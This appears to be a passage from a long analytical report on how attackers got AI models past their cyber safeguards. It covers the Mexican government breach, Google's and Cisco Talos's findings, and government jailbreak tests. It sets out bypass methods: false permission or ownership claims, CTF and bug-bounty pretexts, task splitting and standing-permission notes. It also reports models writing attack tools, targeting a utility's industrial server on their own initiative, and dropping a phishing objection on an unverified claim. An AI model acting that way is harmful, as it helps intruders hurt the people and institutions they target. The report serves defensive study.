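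The attacker could also take a refused request to another chatbot. Bloomberg reports that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or required more information, including for advice on which credentials would open which systems and how likely the operation was to be noticed.

The more striking failures came late in the campaign, when the work no longer resembled a bug bounty. Bug bounties limit testers to named systems, but the attacker asked Claude which other agencies held identity records. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, thought this suggested that the attacker had chosen some of the victims during the campaign.

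The attacker also asked Claude for a web application to look up taxpayers in the tax authority's live data, and used it to produce false tax certificates filled with real details. According to Miranda, the certificates looked genuine, but a proper check would expose them because the attacker could not forge the digital seal.

No honest tester needs a working service for looking up other people's tax records, so the request revealed the attacker's purpose, as the request for ransom notes did in the extortion case. Claude had noticed a smaller inconsistency at the start, when the attacker asked it to delete logs. The published accounts do not show whether it also questioned the request for the lookup service.

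### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, the attacker entered the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, one of Mexico's largest cities. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to study this part of the breach. Dragos' report, *AI in the Breach*, is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

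A water utility's office network handles email, invoices and contracts. Its operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Engineers try to keep the two apart, because an intruder who reaches the OT can interrupt the water supply as well as steal files. Some systems connect the two so that office staff can see readings from the equipment.

Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach the industrial side or knew much about it. The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network in general. Claude found a server that connected it to the industrial side, recognised what the server was and rated it an important target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, identified the login page as the most promising way in and ran automated password guesses against it.

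The guesses failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control systems. Nothing in its account suggests that the water supply was affected. According to SOCRadar, the attacker did get about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids from the utility.

The idea of attacking the campaign's most dangerous target came from Claude's own analysis. This matters for refusal because a safeguard that checked only the attacker's prompts would have found a request to explore an office network, with no mention of water or industrial equipment. A system that monitored Claude's output could have detected that it was describing critical infrastructure and preparing to break into it.

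Dragos found no new techniques and no special ability to attack industrial equipment. It wrote that AI systems capable of disrupting infrastructure on their own had not appeared in the attacks it investigates. Claude made the attacker faster and supplied some knowledge that the attacker lacked. It identified the connecting server within hours of the attacker's entry, and Dragos thinks a person working by hand would have taken considerably longer. Dragos did not run a comparison to test this, and it sells monitoring for industrial networks, one of the measures it recommends.

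Dragos also describes a script of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude, that was the attacker's main tool inside victims' networks. It is close in length to the program that sent server data to OpenAI, and the two may be the same. If so, Claude wrote the software that the attacker used to access OpenAI's model.

The utility appears to have been one of the harder targets. Dragos calls the compromise of the utility's office network significant, but SOCRadar reports that several attempts to move further failed because the utility kept its systems patched and managed its passwords well. Claude helped with those attempts too, so the utility's defences did more to limit the damage than the model's refusals.

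### Disputed facts

Public accounts differ on how many organisations the attacker breached, how long the campaign lasted and whether some of the reported victims were breached. The table combines SOCRadar's list of nine organisations, taken from Gambit's technical report, with the replies Bloomberg received.

| Organisation | What the attacker obtained, according to Gambit | What the organisation told Bloomberg |
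|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No reply |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records | No reply |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected |
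| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records | No reply |
| Monterrey water utility | About 8,500 procurement and bid records | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| Tamaulipas state | Control of its directory of user accounts; no stolen records listed | No reply |
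| Mexico City health department | Access through an email server; no stolen records listed | Not mentioned |

Other sources count ten or more. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten government agencies and a financial institution, while ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reports at least ten agencies and includes the financial institution among them. ThaiCERT may have added one financial victim to Gambit's nine government bodies. This is only a guess, but Trend Micro found that the same attacker had targeted private companies, including financial ones. Nine is the better-supported number for the government alone because it comes with a list.

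The 195 million stolen taxpayer records cannot all belong to different living Mexicans, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. Some presumably belong to companies or to people who have died, and others may be duplicates. Even if the stolen 150 gigabytes contained only these records, each would average less than 800 bytes, enough for a few lines of text but not for scanned documents. Gambit Security also wrote in February that the attacker had taken "295 civil records", apparently leaving out a word such as "million", and Live Science repeated the figure.

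Bloomberg reported that the activity began in December and lasted about a month. Gambit's later report extends it to mid-February, and SOCRadar adds that the attacker was already preparing in November. Oasis Security found that the logs of the intrusion itself start on 27 December. From then to mid-February is about seven weeks, less than the two and a half months that Live Science gives. Bloomberg's estimate of a month may come from Gambit's February statement that the attacker had reached nine institutions within a month of the first break-in, which doesn't mean that the campaign ended then.

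In February, Gambit described the attackers as "a small group of individuals", but Oasis and Check Point describe a single attacker. Nobody has publicly identified the person or people responsible. Gambit's researchers told Bloomberg they did not believe a foreign government was involved.

The water utility's denial covers only the second half of 2025, but Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026, so both accounts can be true. The tax authority based its denial on its access logs, but the attacker had asked Claude from the start to delete logs. Oasis also found files on the attacker's server that appeared to come from a tax system. On balance, the evidence for a breach of the tax authority is strong.

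The Jalisco and electoral institute cases are harder to judge. Gambit gives detailed figures for both and reports that malware was installed across 20 of Jalisco's agencies. But Oasis's published list of targets includes neither, so the public evidence for them comes mainly from Gambit. The electoral institute said only that it had identified no breach, which is weaker than saying that none took place. Jalisco's denial contradicts Gambit's account, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the underlying files.

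Gambit also had a commercial reason to make the breach sound serious. It published the research the day it announced its launch with $61 million in funding, and its February post argues that companies should spend more on recovering from attacks, the problem it offers to solve. Its adjectives and largest totals therefore warrant caution. The central claim about Claude is much better supported, because Oasis and Trend Micro read attacker logs themselves and Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak.

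### Responses and ordinary defences

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It said that it gives Claude examples of such misuse to learn from, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Anthropic did not say in the statement that it had noticed the campaign before Gambit contacted it. In the espionage case, by contrast, its own monitoring had raised an alert within two weeks.

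OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts. It said it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that broke its policies, and that its tools had refused to comply. Its statement does not mention the 2,597 reports that Gambit attributes to GPT-4.1, which are hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI may have meant only the openly malicious requests. Its models could have refused those and still processed the server data, which looked much more ordinary.

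The bans do not seem to have ended the activity. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found apparently related attacks on Mexican organisations in April 2026 and infrastructure still running in June. It traced an earlier stage of that infrastructure to the server Oasis had examined. By April, the attackers were running their own chat interface that let them use models from several companies.

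The Mexican agencies could have prevented much of the damage without any change to the models. Gambit Security wrote in February that "no amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible", but its own technical report describes familiar weaknesses. According to SOCRadar's summary of the report, the attacker's 20 tailored programs exploited 20 flaws already in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Some systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and the attacker moved through networks with stolen passwords that still worked.

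Installing available updates, replacing or isolating unsupported systems and changing credentials regularly would have closed most of these routes. Trend Micro saw the effect at some well-secured organisations, where the attacker got in but the agent found no way to reach other machines.

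## False claims of ownership, study and competition: Google's reports and Cisco Talos's recovered logs

The Mexican attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty. Google has caught other intruders posing as students or competition players after its Gemini models refused to help them. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, later recovered conversations in which users often got help just by saying they owned the equipment or had permission.

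### Students and competition players

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The group asked again, posing as a player in a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), a hacking competition played on systems built for the purpose. Gemini then gave the group information that could help it exploit the system.

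The attacker had changed only the cover story and still had a real target. The pretext suits this kind of request because CTF players are supposed to break in, and the organisers have agreed to it in advance. Google notes that the same prompts would be innocent from an actual player.

The group seemed to learn from this success. It mentioned a competition at the start of many later prompts and kept using the pretext for several weeks, according to Joyce (2025) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter from Google's cloud business. The group got advice from Gemini on its next steps. It used the pretext for work on phishing, on exploiting particular software and email services, and on web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely.

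MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, had relied on publicly available attack tools and was now writing its own. When Gemini refused some of its requests, the group claimed to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not say what Gemini supplied in response, so this case is weaker evidence than the first that such claims work.

The group also asked Gemini for help with a script that received and ran encrypted commands. The text it submitted included the address of its control server and the encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. Anyone who asks a commercial model to fix a program has to show that program to the company that runs the model, and the company can act on what it sees even if a cover story has gotten the model to help.

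In both cases, Google disabled the accounts and other resources the groups were using. It also used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini so that they would refuse this kind of help in future. These reports include no test of how well the changes worked, and similar stories continued to appear in later editions.

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a Chinese group, APT31, that posed as a security researcher trying out a tool. Under this cover, the group directed Gemini to analyse weaknesses and draw up test plans for specific American targets. The report covers the last quarter of 2025, so some of this activity may predate Google's changes.

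Another group, UNC2814, gave the false role to Gemini instead of claiming one itself. According to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and then asked about flaws in routers and similar devices. This makes a request look like part of an expert's normal work, even though the user has claimed nothing about themselves. Google describes the prompt as an attempted jailbreak but does not say how much help the group got.

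Google Threat Intelligence Group writes in the February report that UNC795, a Chinese group, triggered Gemini's safety systems and that Gemini did not comply with the group's attempts to create forbidden tools. The group still used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for every stage of its attacks.

Some requests need no cover story. The February report also describes malware that Google calls HONESTCUE, which asks Gemini for short pieces of ordinary code while it runs and uses them to install more malware. Google thinks a model would be unlikely to judge such a request malicious if it saw only that request.

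### Logs left on attackers' machines

Google can see what people type into Gemini, but not what they ask other companies' models. Files on an attacker's own computer can show both.

In a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, the model runs in a data centre, while a program on the user's computer sends it prompts, carries out its commands and stores records locally. Nebulock, a security company, lists the full conversation history among the files that Claude Code stores. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) maps the files that several such tools leave behind. It describes them as a risk to honest developers too, because an intruder who finds them can use them to plan the next step of an attack.

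Researchers can read logs that attackers leave accessible. The hackers in the Talos study accidentally exposed theirs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), much as the Mexican attacker had. Logs can also turn up on a victim's machine. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who launched attacks from somebody else's server. The server's owner copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine.

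Such records are often incomplete. For one operator who stole credentials from web servers, Talos had the finished tools and the written instructions for the model, but no conversation. In another case, it had the conversation but not the text files the user discussed with the model.

### A plain claim of permission

Talos's study, published on 4 August 2026, found that users usually got models to comply just by saying the work was allowed. Most succeeded without any technical trick, such as encoding a request to disguise it. Talos saw this across the models and platforms it examined.

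It describes several ways around the safeguards:

- Ownership claims: the user says the equipment or website is theirs.
- Competition and bug bounty labels: the user presents a real target as an exercise or as one that outsiders may test.
- Task splitting: the user spreads the risky work over several sessions and files.
- Standing permission: the user writes an approval or an expert role into notes that the model reads in every session.
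- Neutral wording: the user describes the steps of an attack in harmless terms.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* leads with task splitting, but Talos names ownership claims as one of the most common methods. Talos does not give counts, so it is unclear which method is more common.

The study's main weakness is that Talos does not say how many logs, users or requests it examined, or how often the models refused, so readers cannot turn its "most" into a success rate. How Talos obtained the logs could also bias the results in either direction. Careful attackers are less likely to expose their files, so the collection probably contains too few of them. People who gave up after an early refusal would have left little worth finding, which would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

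Talos also seldom identifies the model used in a conversation, so the study cannot show whose safeguards worked better or whether newer models have improved.

Some of the claims may have been true. Talos acknowledges it is hard to tell a real testing job from a cover story. It judged that one set of files came from a legitimate researcher, whose instructions listed exactly which systems a private bug bounty covered. The model cooperated and helped produce more than 40 findings.

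Cisco sells security products, and Talos uses the study to urge companies to adopt AI agents for defence, so it has a reason to present the threat as serious. But Google sells Gemini, so it benefits from showing that Gemini refuses. Both describe users who got help by telling a story that nobody had verified, and so do the companies that examined the Mexican logs. The method clearly works in some cases, but the evidence does not show how often.

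### An objection after delivery

In one conversation Talos recovered, a user wanted software for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until ordinary users can't reach it. The user claimed they had built DDoS protection for a home network and wanted to test it. The model asked about the target, accepted the answers and began writing the software.

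The user knew what the software should do but had little idea how it worked. Talos noticed that the user described the supposed tests as attacks, which people testing their own defences seldom do, but the model still provided the tools.

The user then complained that some machines were not connecting properly, and these complaints revealed what the software was for. The machines were Android TVs, and Talos concludes from the conversation that the user already controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The user kept asking for changes, and the model began to object. Talos thinks the number of connecting devices probably prompted the objections.

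The user insisted that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers) under the user's control. The model had accepted the first story but rejected this one. It objected more firmly and kept objecting through repeated attempts to persuade it. Persistence had worked in the Mexican breach, but Talos reports no sign that it worked here.

By then, though, the user had the basic tool, and a refusal could not take back code already delivered. The most important request was the first one, to build the software. It met the least resistance because the user's story was still plausible and the Android TVs had not come up. A safeguard that requires clear proof of bad intent may not get it until someone is already using the model's output.

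The late objection still had some effect, because the user could not maintain the software alone and had to argue with the model again for every repair. Talos reports no attack carried out with the tool.

### An objection withdrawn

The second conversation was about bulk email, not a break-in, but it shows the model's reasoning before and after a single claim that appears false.

Over five sessions, the user had a model build and run a system to find out which of tens of millions of email addresses still worked. The user described this as cleaning a mailing list. The system sent a real message to each address and treated delivery as proof that someone still used it. The messages posed as routine account or privacy notices from Tubely, an old social networking site.

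The user asked whether this was legal, and the model's first answer was sound. It distinguished cleaning a list of people who had signed up from writing to people on unrelated lists. One list held 20 million shoppers from another company, BigBasket, who had not signed up to Tubely. A notice about their "account" would imply a relationship that might not exist, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent".

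The user disputed the model's reading of the law. The model conceded the general point but kept its main objection that American law forbids deceptive headers in commercial email and that sending account notices to people without accounts was a problem.

Then the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former Tubely users. The model reversed its assessment without asking for evidence. It now called the subject lines "completely accurate" and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also offered an excuse that the user had not, suggesting that the other companies' names on the data files were just labels Tubely's staff had given to batches of exported addresses.

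The user had contradicted this elsewhere by describing the files as separate audiences from different sources. A model usually can't check an ordinary claim of permission from the text, but here the model had just been discussing the evidence against the claim, and it explained that evidence away.

Talos found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had asked people for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Even if some of the addresses came from the old site, they may have belonged to people who never joined it.

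The model kept working as the project's main developer, often from instructions of only a few words. It also drafted a mobile game campaign that played on a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and made unsupported claims about which side was winning. Talos could not confirm that anyone sent the campaign's messages.

Technical faults held the project back more than the model's objections did. The digital signature that lets email providers verify a sender failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began limiting the project's mail. The model spent a substantial part of the sessions fixing problems it had introduced.

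### Uneven refusals

In other logs, models refused one dangerous task and helped the same person with another. A Portuguese-speaking operator, apparently a fairly junior security tester, used a model in 64 sessions to test Brazilian shopping and healthcare sites, among others. The model refused to run someone else's attack code against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also refused to build a fake personnel form for collecting passwords.

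In other sessions, the operator made a brief claim to own the site or server before active attacks began, including password guessing. One run tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. Some of the operator's work looks like real consultancy, so the model may have been right to help with part of it. But the operator acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target, and the logs show later password guessing against it.

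The competition story that had worked on Gemini also appears in the Talos logs. A Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a CTF, although the targets seemed to be live services, including platforms that stream from surveillance cameras. The model took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. It found a way to watch recordings without an account and built software to play and save them. Real cameras do not belong in a CTF, so the model could have seen that the story did not match the targets. It later tried to take over one of the servers but failed for technical reasons.

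Models sometimes asked for proof. When a user who seemed to be a beginner asked for tests of one company's systems, the model replied that testing without authorisation would break American computer crime law, and asked for a link to the bug bounty or a written statement of what the tester was allowed to do. In another exchange, it offered to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, with or without a bounty. That limit is useful because it holds even if the user is lying. At other times, the user only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty.

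### What the user's skill changed

Talos concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Four of its cases show the range.

| User | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Android TV operator with little understanding of programming | Wrote DDoS software | Basic tools delivered; later work met repeated objections |
| Bulk-mail operator who knew email well but was a weaker programmer | Built and ran a mailing platform | Sent real mail, with persistent faults |
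| French-speaking credential thief, competent at running attacks but a limited programmer | Helped turn public research on a known flaw into a program for collecting passwords and keys | Files apparently from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 |
| Operators of Hephaestus, an automated attack framework | Carried out attacks from the first search to lasting access, with nobody at the keyboard | Several successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |

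Refusals also hinder beginners more than experienced operators. The Android TV operator depended on the model for every repair, so a refusal could hold up the whole project. The Hephaestus operators planned for refusals from the start. Like GTG-1002, they divided each attack into narrow jobs, which they gave to more than a dozen agents and described in neutral terms. Talos found almost no sign that the models refused.

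Skill here means more than programming. The bulk-mail operator understood how email providers judge and limit senders, and noticed when the model's figures were implausible, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The operator couldn't fix the fault but knew enough to have the model look for it.

Google puts more weight on how AI helps weaker attackers. In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that these tools let low-level attackers develop sophisticated software whatever their technical ability. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) makes a similar point about scale. Its main example is TeamPCP, a criminal group that used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. But TeamPCP is not a beginner, since it has repeatedly attacked widely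 used software and writes its own malware. The Talos cases suggest that a beginner can now get a working tool but will struggle to improve it or keep it running.

Neither Google nor Talos compares the same person's work with and without AI. Talos also judges skill partly from the tools people built, which makes it hard to separate what the users knew from what the model added.

Ready-made frameworks may narrow the gap, because they come with the division of work that skilled operators devise for themselves. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that several groups have carried out real intrusions with open-source agent frameworks designed for penetration tests. In November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other fields. *Google warns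 of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that asked Gemini to help design its own framework. For now, according to Markovic, the frameworks can find and exploit simple weaknesses, but they leave traces that make them easier to catch.

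## Government tests of cyber safeguards: how much effort a jailbreak takes

The recovered logs show intruders getting past refusals, but not how hard this is. Government testers measure the difficulty by trying to break a model's safeguards themselves and timing how long it takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which began testing advanced AI systems in 2023, has published such results for several fields, including computer intrusion.

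### How the institute tests safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how the institute tests safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's policies. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests.

The institute calls a universal jailbreak strong if it reliably produces forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, and an attacker gains little from a model that complies but gives wrong answers.

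The testers get more access than a real attacker would. For tests of biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development and to its classifier system.

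Testers call this grey-box access because they can see part of the system's workings. It saves them a lot of guessing, since they may learn which safeguard stopped a request and why, while an ordinary user learns only that it failed.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the number of hours an expert needs to find one distinguishes systems better than a pass or fail would. That number also roughly indicates who else could do it. Many people can manage an attack that takes an expert ten minutes, but far fewer can manage one that takes an expert a full day. The institute expects novices to need far longer than its own staff.

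Expert hours are still an imperfect measure of effort. Testers with grey-box access probably need fewer hours than equally skilled outsiders would. But the figure covers only the work of finding a jailbreak, and once someone publishes one, others can skip most of that work.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool could use computing time instead of expert time, which further complicates measuring the effort a jailbreak takes.

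### Six hours for GPT-5.5

The institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model carries out a series of actions. OpenAI reports these results in the system card, its document on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

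That last result makes the test relevant to real intrusions. In the Mexican breach, Claude Code ran an average of 156 commands per session, so a jailbreak that stopped working after one forbidden answer would have been of limited use.

OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the testers could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

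OpenAI ran separate tests with outside experts and reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those experts had found and OpenAI had verified. OpenAI does not say whether the final version blocked the institute's jailbreak, and blocking known attacks is only weak evidence that it would block new ones.

The six-hour figure comes from one team's work on one version of the safeguards, and another team might have needed much more or less time. "Every query" means every query on OpenAI's list, whose length the system card does not give.

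The figure is also not directly comparable to the 40 minutes or less that the Mexican attacker needed to overcome Claude's first refusals. That attacker used a different company's model and wanted help with one job rather than a method that would work for any job.

### Why progress in biology may not carry over

The institute's clearest evidence of progress comes from two models released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for each. The first took ten minutes because the model still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. The institute links such gains to extra layers of protection, including classifiers, and to developers finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

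Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields, so the fortyfold increase does not describe cyber safeguards. For this comparison, the institute measured how often the models complied, but it warns that compliance may not reflect the real risk, because an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

The time it takes to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies said that its experts needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally intelligent in both cases, so the difference must come from how well its developer had guarded against each kind of request.

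More capable models do not seem to be safer by default. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvements to effort and investment instead.

Developers build some safeguards for a single field. A monitoring model that screens for dangerous biology will not detect someone breaking into a server. Several companies also concentrated their efforts on biological weapons first.

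Dual use also makes it harder to build safeguards for cyber than for biology. Blocking detailed questions about growing dangerous viruses inconveniences relatively few people, but blocking questions about software flaws would affect administrators and testers every day.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, fit this pattern. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult examples that the system should flag. It caught 94.8% of the biological examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones, so its miss rate was nearly four times as high for cyber. Some of that gap may be because the cyber examples were harder.

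The six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 is much closer to the best biological result than to ten minutes. This suggests OpenAI's work on cyber safeguards had some effect, but the models and tests differ too much to say how large it was.

### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

The institute tested GPT-5.6 repeatedly before its release and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then tried to fix them. According to OpenAI, the testers could read its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and could see immediately how its classifiers labelled each attempt.

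The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability on public tests. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

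OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious cyber work with an agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would struggle to finish. If a jailbreak works on 90% of turns, independently each time, the chance that it works on 50 turns in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker can retry a failed turn, but every retry takes time and may attract attention.

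Intruders in the real cases avoided this effort by using standing instructions, which carried over between sessions, or task splitting, which may need no jailbreak at all. The hours an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak are therefore a poor measure of how well a safeguard handles task splitting.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years for a single chip. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions each, and got these results:

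| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, for comparison | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards OpenAI first tested | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI added further protections | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. The final 0% applies only to this jailbreak. The institute's experts kept finding other jailbreaks, even though OpenAI had used far more computing power to search for them than most attackers could afford.

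### The models of September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rates "Critical", its highest level, for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking Astra would therefore give an attacker more capability than jailbreaking an earlier model.

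OpenAI tested Astra and related models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the outer safeguards removed, so the results reflect only what the models had learned to refuse.

| Share of jailbreak prompts resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Severe biological risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The comparison favours the newer models, because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat earlier versions of GPT. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training.

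The two smaller models also show that resistance in one field does not predict resistance in another. GPT-6 Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol on cyber prompts and worse on biological ones. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

Fixed prompts do not test a model against a persistent attacker, so OpenAI also used attackers that read the model's replies and changed their approach over several turns. A model passes this test only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. That is demanding, since a model that resisted 91.5% of independent attempts would get through ten in a row only about 41% of the time. OpenAI found that Astra did better than its predecessors on this test, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as more robust over longer sequences of actions.

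Four private red-teaming organisations then tested Astra with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it able to do relevant tasks well. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

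This is a better result than for GPT-5.6, but it does not directly replace the institute's tests. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing gives no result from the institute, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. OpenAI says the private testers saw which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but does not say they could read the monitor's reasoning, as testers of GPT-5.6 could. If they could not, finding a jailbreak would have been harder.

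### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, a more restricted version of its Mythos 5 model, also produced strong results before a setback. In an automated test, attackers had up to 400 turns to get the model to perform an offensive cyber task, and could go back and try again when it blocked them. SC Media reported that they succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and did not represent real cyber work. It also said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the release version on more complex and realistic tasks.

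Anthropic also opened the safeguards to a public bug bounty. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for particular tasks.

The 1,000 hours of testing had not ruled out a jailbreak that would worry the US government. The government later suspended Fable 5's availability for two weeks over one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic trained a new filter to block such jailbreaks, but it also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

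The 1,000 hours also cannot be compared with the institute's six hours for GPT-5.5. Many bounty participants may have lacked the skill and inside information of the institute's experts, and hours spread over many people are not equivalent to continuous work by one team. Anthropic has pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one. Without such a standard, a company can report "no universal jailbreaks" under a definition that another company would not use.

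### The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested chatbots in spring 2026 without the developer cooperation that the British institute gets. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, made public in November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours.

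Two of the four chatbots gave information about an explosive device, and the other two about physical attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. None of the scenarios was a cyberattack, so the grid results do not show whether any of the chatbots would help someone break into a utility's computers.

The tests are still relevant to how people get past safeguards. On all four services, GAO's prompts triggered protections that included refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts. GAO got around them with what it calls common bypass techniques. Because the tests were covert, its staff presumably had no inside knowledge of the safeguards, so they were closer to the position of an ordinary attacker than the institute's testers were.

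The 12-hour limit covers the time to produce one complete plan, while the institute's hours measure the time to find a jailbreak that works on many requests. GAO notes that the time to produce a plan could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The results also do not rank the companies, because GAO assigned each chatbot to a scenario at random and labelled the results only by letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

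GAO went beyond counting forbidden answers and used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the chatbots' plans were viable. The information in the plans was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours, work that GAO says would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

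## Why refusal training leaves the route open

Government testers and intruders have both bypassed models' refusal training. This training teaches a model to respond well to the examples in a training set, but real conversations differ from those examples. Some of the differences involve facts that no training can give the model.

### What the training optimises

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the conversation and its reply so far. Refusal training changes these probabilities.

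Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, analyse two common ways of doing this. In supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI also uses, the developer supplies a harmful request *x* and a written refusal *r*. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log *p*(next token of *r* | *x* and the tokens of *r* so far)

The sum runs over the whole refusal. It is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability.

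Direct preference optimisation also uses a harmful reply *h* to the same request, and minimises a different quantity:

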